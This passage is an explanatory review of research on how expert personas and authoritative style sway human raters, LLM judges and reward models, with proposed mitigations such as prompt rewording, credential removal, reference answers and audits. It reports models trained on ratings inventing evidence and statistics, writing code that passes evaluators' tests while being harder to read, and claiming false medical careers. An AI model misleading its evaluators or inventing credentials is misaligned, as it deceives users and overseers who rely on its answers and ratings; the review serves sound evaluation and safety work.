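Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators also made more mistakes overall, so the additional right answers they accepted did not make up for the additional wrong ones. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded answers for matching the answer key, false acceptance rose much less.

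The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, quoted the passage selectively, and defended wrong choices with more consistent arguments and subtler fallacies. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

Wen and colleagues do not list claimed expertise among these behaviors. This is only weak evidence that training wouldn't teach it, because training of this kind mostly strengthens things a model already writes occasionally, and a model arguing about a passage has little reason to call itself a physician.

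Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may explain much of the experiment's result. According to the longer version of their critique on LessWrong, the code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482, so the model usually couldn't have known the answer, and the reward models were never given the passages.

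Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model, this time supplying the full text, using a newer model and letting it reason step by step. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two settings.

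The original authors reply that training software commonly cuts text. They also say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

That defense makes the experiment more relevant to personas but less relevant to training in general. A reward model without access to the passage can't score right answers much higher than wrong ones, so an answer's score depends largely on its manner. A crowd worker comparing two specialist answers may be in much the same position. For answers that raters can check, the better guide is the rerun, in which training made the model more accurate.

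### Jargon, citations and "I am a woman"

Claimed expertise can spread through RLHF only if the reward model gives it a bonus. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test related signs.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested jargon, which is part of expert style. For each of 100 questions, a language model rewrote an answer to add technical terms, then rewrote it again to remove them, so that both versions had been rewritten. Four reward models disagreed with the majority of three human raters on more than half of the pairs, and preferred the jargon more often than people did.

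The reward models may have learned this from their training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a lead of just under 0.2, about half the bonus in the invented example. The answers with jargon may also have been better, which would justify some of that lead.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for features that the reward model RM-Mistral-7B might reward without good reason. Using 50 pairs of answers, they identified six, including a "polished prestige style" that makes similar content seem more expert. In their example, "You can expect" becomes "You may anticipate".

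Legal answers gave a different result. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared sound answers with versions padded with legal jargon. All eight reward models preferred the sound answer in most pairs (61% to 87%). However, a language model had rewritten only the padded version, so the reward models may have been reacting to other traces of the rewrite. When the flawed version cited invented court cases, the models preferred the sound answer in 34% to 98% of pairs, and two of the eight usually preferred the flawed version.

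Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, come closest to testing the effect of a claim about the author. They put "I am a woman" or "I am black" at the start of the better answer and counted how many correct verdicts from seven reward models became wrong. They also tested citations by adding them to the worse answer and removing or weakening them in the better one.

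| Change | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Citation favoring the worse answer | 3.5% to 12.4% |
| "I am a woman" before the better answer | 15% to 35% |
| "I am black" before the better answer | 18% to 55% |

Reward models can react to a first-person statement about the author, but in this test the statement made the better answer less likely to win. The test had no neutral opening for comparison, so some of the effect may come from starting an answer with any irrelevant sentence. In that case, opening with "I am a physician" could lower an answer's score too.

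In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, overconfidence and agreement with the user.

### The missing training run

The evidence shows that training on ratings can reward a convincing manner, at least when the reward model can't check the answer, and that some reward models give higher scores to answers with jargon. It doesn't show that such training teaches models to write "as a physician", because none of the reward-model tests varied a professional credential, and neither PRISM nor Wen and colleagues report whether claims of expertise became more common during training.

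The bonus of 0.4 is an assumption, and the real figure could be negative. Most of the LLM judges in the citation tests avoided answers with invented references. Training with a reward model that treated invented credentials the same way would make the persona rarer.

A researcher could easily measure the bonus by having a reward model score the right and wrong answers used to test raters, each with and without the physician's opening. The bonus is the average increase in score when the opening is added. Calculating it separately for right and wrong answers would show whether the opening raises the scores of wrong answers more.

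To find out whether the claims spread, the researcher would then train a model against that reward model and regularly count the claims in its answers to questions with no role prompt. The starting model would have to make such claims occasionally, or training would have almost nothing to strengthen. A second run that rewarded only correct answers would show whether the ratings caused any increase.

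## Keeping the persona from influencing the rating

Developers can reduce an expert persona's influence without knowing exactly how much it raises ratings. They can change the prompt, the text that raters see, the scoring instructions, and the checks they run on the ratings. Changes at the earlier stages tend to take less work, because nobody has to remove or discount a credential that the model never writes.

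### Writing the prompt

The prompt "You are an experienced emergency physician" leaves the model to infer what the developer wants from a physician. The developer can ask for it directly: "Explain to a worried parent how to stop a child's nosebleed. Use everyday words and numbered steps, and say when to go to hospital." This prompt specifies the task, audience and format, and gives the model no biography to repeat.

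Nobody seems to have tested this exact swap against an answer key, so the case for it is indirect. In most accuracy tests the title added little or nothing, so dropping it shouldn't reduce accuracy much. The main risk is losing a useful side effect of the title, such as the higher safety scores from Xiao and colleagues' specialist prompts, so a developer who wants warnings should ask for them explicitly.

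Some products need a character, such as a simulated surgeon for students to interview. Their prompts can still permit the model to describe itself truthfully. Diep tested this on the sixteen models from the disclosure audit, using the neurosurgeon persona and the same four questions about its expertise. Each model had 50 conversations under each version of the prompt.

| Change to the neurosurgeon prompt | Answers that disclosed an AI |
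|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" instead of "You are" | 12.4% |
| Added "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| Added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

The general honesty instruction barely helped, perhaps because it leaves unclear whether playing a role counts as dishonest. The roleplay wording made disclosure rarer, and the models may have interpreted it as an instruction to stay in character.

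The specific instruction raised disclosure by more than 10 points in 12 of the 16 models, but the change ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 89.5, so a developer has to test the instruction on the model they're using. Even with the instruction, models didn't mention being an AI in a third of their answers, whereas they almost always did when they had no professional persona.

The sentence is easy to add, but it applies only when somebody asks. The model can still write "As a physician, I advise you to tilt your head back" when asked about nosebleeds. It can also mention being an AI and still describe an invented residency, and Diep counted such answers as disclosure. An explicit ban, such as "Never claim a licence, training or patients", would cover both cases, but Diep didn't test one.

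### Removing labels and credentials before the rating

Source labels such as "[Answer written by a physician]" are the easiest influence to remove, since raters can't respond to a label they never see. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judges most often raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's, regardless of who had produced it.

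Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured how hiding who wrote each answer affects a model's mistakes. In their experiment, a model answered a question, read another model's answer and could then revise its own. The usual prompt showed which answer was whose. The researchers removed that information and put the answers in random order.

Hiding identity made Qwen2.5-32B 64.3% less likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one after a disagreement on 272 medical exam questions. It made the model only 14.9% less likely to correct a wrong answer, so it mostly removed harmful deference.

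Those labels marked which answer was a model's own, not which came from an expert. Choi and colleagues also ran a version in which one model had a doctor persona. Anonymity reduced agreement with the doctor from 52% to 35%, and with a general assistant by the same proportion, from 64% to 43%. But their printed prompts don't identify which answer came from the doctor, so this result can't show how hiding a medical title would affect agreement. The samples may also have been small, since the percentages could come from as few as 23 disagreements for the doctor and 14 for the assistant.

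Claimed credentials need more care because they are part of the answer. An editor can delete "As a physician, I advise you to" without losing any of the advice. But "In my practice, patients who tilted their heads back often swallowed blood" combines an invented career with a real warning, and the editor should keep the warning. A language model can make these edits, but it might also soften or correct the advice, so a person should compare a sample of the answers before and after editing.

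Hiding a credential from raters doesn't stop the model from writing it. If raters approve the edited answer and the developer trains on the original, the rating neither rewards nor penalizes "as a physician". The developer should therefore record each invented credential before deleting it and apply a separate penalty. The developer should also give the reward model the edited text, both when it learns from the ratings and when it scores new answers. Otherwise it will score phrases that no rater has assessed.

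Users who can't check the advice may need to know that a physician reviewed it, and removing a true label would keep that from them. The developer can show the label to users but hide it from the people who check the content.

### Why expert style is harder to remove

Removing the expert style from an answer often removes content too. Mammen and colleagues wrote expert-sounding and lay versions of the same correct answers for the experiment in which subtracting an expert style from a model's activations made the model less deferential. The expert version on CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, explains that it comes from a bacterial immune system and cuts both strands of DNA. The lay version compares it to find-and-replace in a Word document. Rewriting the expert version as the lay one would delete the mechanism, which is what a rater ought to check.

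An editor who simplifies nosebleed advice shouldn't turn "pinch just above the nostrils for 10 to 15 minutes" into "pinch your nose for a while".

Restyling also solves only part of the problem. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), it reduced LLM judges' bias towards their own answers but didn't remove it. Llama-3.1-8B's bias score, for example, fell from 18.7% to 7.2%. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 maths solutions that judges had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format. The judges still misgraded 64 of them by that much, so they mostly had trouble with the students' reasoning.

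For most pipelines, it seems sensible to remove bold type and decorative headings with a program, leave the vocabulary unchanged, and address style in the scoring instructions.

### Scoring correctness separately

Raters should score correctness, depth and clarity separately. The wrong nosebleed answer can then get 1 for correctness and 5 for clarity, whereas a single overall score might hide the mistake.

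There is little evidence that separate scores alone are enough. Soumik tried a rubric covering accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, but the significant gains came from other methods or from combining the rubric with step-by-step reasoning and a second comparison in reverse order. That combination raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It needs two calls per comparison, but each evaluation with Gemini cost only about a tenth of a cent.

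People may also prefer expert style, so a judge that agrees with them more often isn't necessarily better at judging facts. Soumik's judges could also pick a winner regardless of the accuracy scores they gave. A developer who wants correctness to count should use those scores directly.

Even a separate correctness score can be too generous. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters scored a policy chatbot for students from 0 to 2. Their average scores were close on whether the answers were grounded in the retrieved documents (1.67 against 1.63), which GPT-5.4 was given. On correctness, GPT-5.4's average was 1.44 and the humans' was 1.24, and they agreed on individual answers only slightly more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.14).

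### Giving raters something to check against

Reference answers can let non-specialists check answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers graded legal answers using the official answer and the relevant documents. They agreed closely (kappa 0.88), and according to the paper, the task didn't require legal expertise. An LLM judge accepted about 3% of the answers the humans had marked wrong and rejected 15% of those they had marked right, sometimes because it considered them too vague.

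Somebody has to write the references and keep them up to date, and the references can introduce errors of their own. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* warns that judges mark down correct answers that the reference omits. If the reference on nosebleeds mentions only pinching the nose, a judge might reject good advice to lean forward.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that references help more when the prompt explains how to use them. But one of its prompts tells the judge to match style as well as meaning. If physicians wrote the references, that instruction could lead the judge to reward expert style again, so a prompt for rating correctness should ask the judge to compare only the claims.

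LLM judges don't always follow the reference, either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that judges often relied on what they had learned in training instead. Common changes to the prompt didn't solve this. The habit would do harm if medical guidance had changed since the judge's training, though it may be sensible when the reference is wrong.

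If an answer cites sources, a judge can also check whether each source supports the claim attached to it. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) uses narrow factual criteria for this check instead of a rating of overall quality.

Human raters need the same help, since the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most errors even when told to look facts up. Showing them the NHS page next to the nosebleed answer would probably work better. Where no good reference exists, the developer has to pay for raters who know the subject.

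### Warning the judge about authority

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested two ways to reduce LLM judges' bias toward authoritative-sounding answers. For 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, they had a language model add invented citations and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers and make the right answers sound casual. Judges then had to pick the correct answer from each pair.

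In one method, the judge was warned beforehand that citations and academic language don't make an answer correct. In the other, called self-debiasing, the judge gave a verdict, then examined it for signs of bias and decided again.

| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning beforehand | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
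| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The warning worked better than self-debiasing for all three judges. Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 pairs wrong with the standard prompt. The warning corrected 62 of these mistakes, and self-debiasing corrected only 28. Opus still got 47 pairs wrong with the warning, so the warning must also have introduced about three new mistakes.

Self-debiasing often failed because the judge justified its first choice with a reason that seemed unbiased. One question asked what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. On review, Claude recognised that the paper was fraudulent but kept the answer that cited it, because that answer seemed more relevant to the question.

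The warning adds only a paragraph to the prompt, while self-debiasing needs two more calls per verdict. Self-debiasing usually did better on other biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

The results probably overstate how well both methods work. The authority was always attached to the wrong answer, so, as in Lukassen and colleagues' citation tests, a judge could score well just by avoiding the answer with the authority. Yin and colleagues also report no scores for the same pairs without the added authority, so some of the original mistakes may have had another cause. Before using the warning, a developer should test it with credentials on right answers as well as wrong ones.

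### Auditing the ratings

An audit mixes answers known to be right or wrong into the raters' normal work, some with the persona and some without. Reading the judges' explanations can't replace this audit, because Marioriyad and colleagues found that judges almost never mention the source labels that sway them.

Why a judge rejects an answer also matters. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice when an answer relies on a document that has since been replaced. A judge got credit only if it named the document and said that it had been replaced. Similarly, a judge that rejects "As a physician, I advise you to tilt your head back" because an AI can't be a physician hasn't noticed that the advice is bad, and might accept the same advice without the persona.

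The audit gives the share of right answers accepted (H) and the false acceptance rate (F). Together they correct the overall acceptance rate:

share of answers that are right = (acceptance rate − F) ÷ (H − F)

In the invented training example, raters accepted 72.4% of the answers with the persona. They accepted 88% of the correct answers and 42% of the incorrect ones, and correcting for these rates gives the true accuracy of 66%. If the developer instead used the rates measured without the persona, 80% and 30%, the estimated accuracy would be almost 85%. The audit therefore has to measure error rates separately for answers with and without the persona.

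*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds judges' error rates into its estimates in a similar way. According to the paper, most pipelines either treat verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections. The method corrects averages but can't identify which individual ratings are wrong, so it can't clean up training data. It also needs a fresh supply of answers with known marks, because raters may come to recognise old ones.

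### Why a disclaimer isn't enough

A company might prefer to keep the persona and add a warning for users. A German team tested such a warning on 508 people before its study comparing a scientist with a chatbot on sunscreen. Everyone read the same conversation with a fictional chatbot about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be poor.

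The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the researchers had decided in advance would matter. More than half the participants failed a question about whether they had seen information on the chatbot's sources, but excluding them didn't change the results much.

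The study could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. The chatbot's information was also correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether a disclaimer helps people reject wrong answers. But a disclaimer didn't reduce trust in Metzger and colleagues' experiment either.

Even an effective general disclaimer would probably make people more suspicious of right and wrong answers alike, since it doesn't identify which claim to doubt. It also leaves "as a physician" in the text.

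### A medical chatbot with a good manner and a false career

Suppose a clinic's chatbot is prompted with "You are a caring physician with 20 years of experience." Patients like its calm tone. When one asks about a nosebleed, the chatbot writes: "In my 20 years of practice, nearly every nosebleed I've seen stopped at home. Sit down, lean forward and pinch your nose for 10 to 15 minutes."

The instructions are right, but the only support for the reassurance is a made-up career. The clinic has to find a source for "nearly every nosebleed" or drop the claim.

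It then writes a new prompt: "Answer patients' questions calmly and in everyday language. Say what to do now, then when to get urgent help. You are an AI. Never claim a licence, training or patients. If someone asks who you are or how you know something, answer honestly."

The clinic asks both versions the same 500 questions. Clinicians grade correctness against reference answers, reading edited text that omits the credentials. Patients rate the tone of the full answers, and a separate group rates the old answers with the credentials deleted. The results below are invented.

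| Version | Correct | Tone (1 to 5) | Answers with invented credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 91% | 4.5 | 30% |
| Old answers, credentials deleted | 91% | 4.4 | 0% |
| New prompt | 91% | 4.4 | 1% |

Given these results, the clinic should switch to the new prompt. Patients mostly valued the manner, which the new prompt keeps without the career, and accuracy hasn't changed. A filter can catch the remaining 1% before patients see it, but the clinic should still test the new version by asking it directly, many times, whether it is a doctor.

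If the tone score had dropped only with the new prompt, to 3.8 for example, the clinic should rewrite its instructions about tone. If deleting the credentials had caused the same drop, patients would have been responding to the career itself. The clinic would still have to remove the career, but it could have a real physician review the answers and tell patients about the review.
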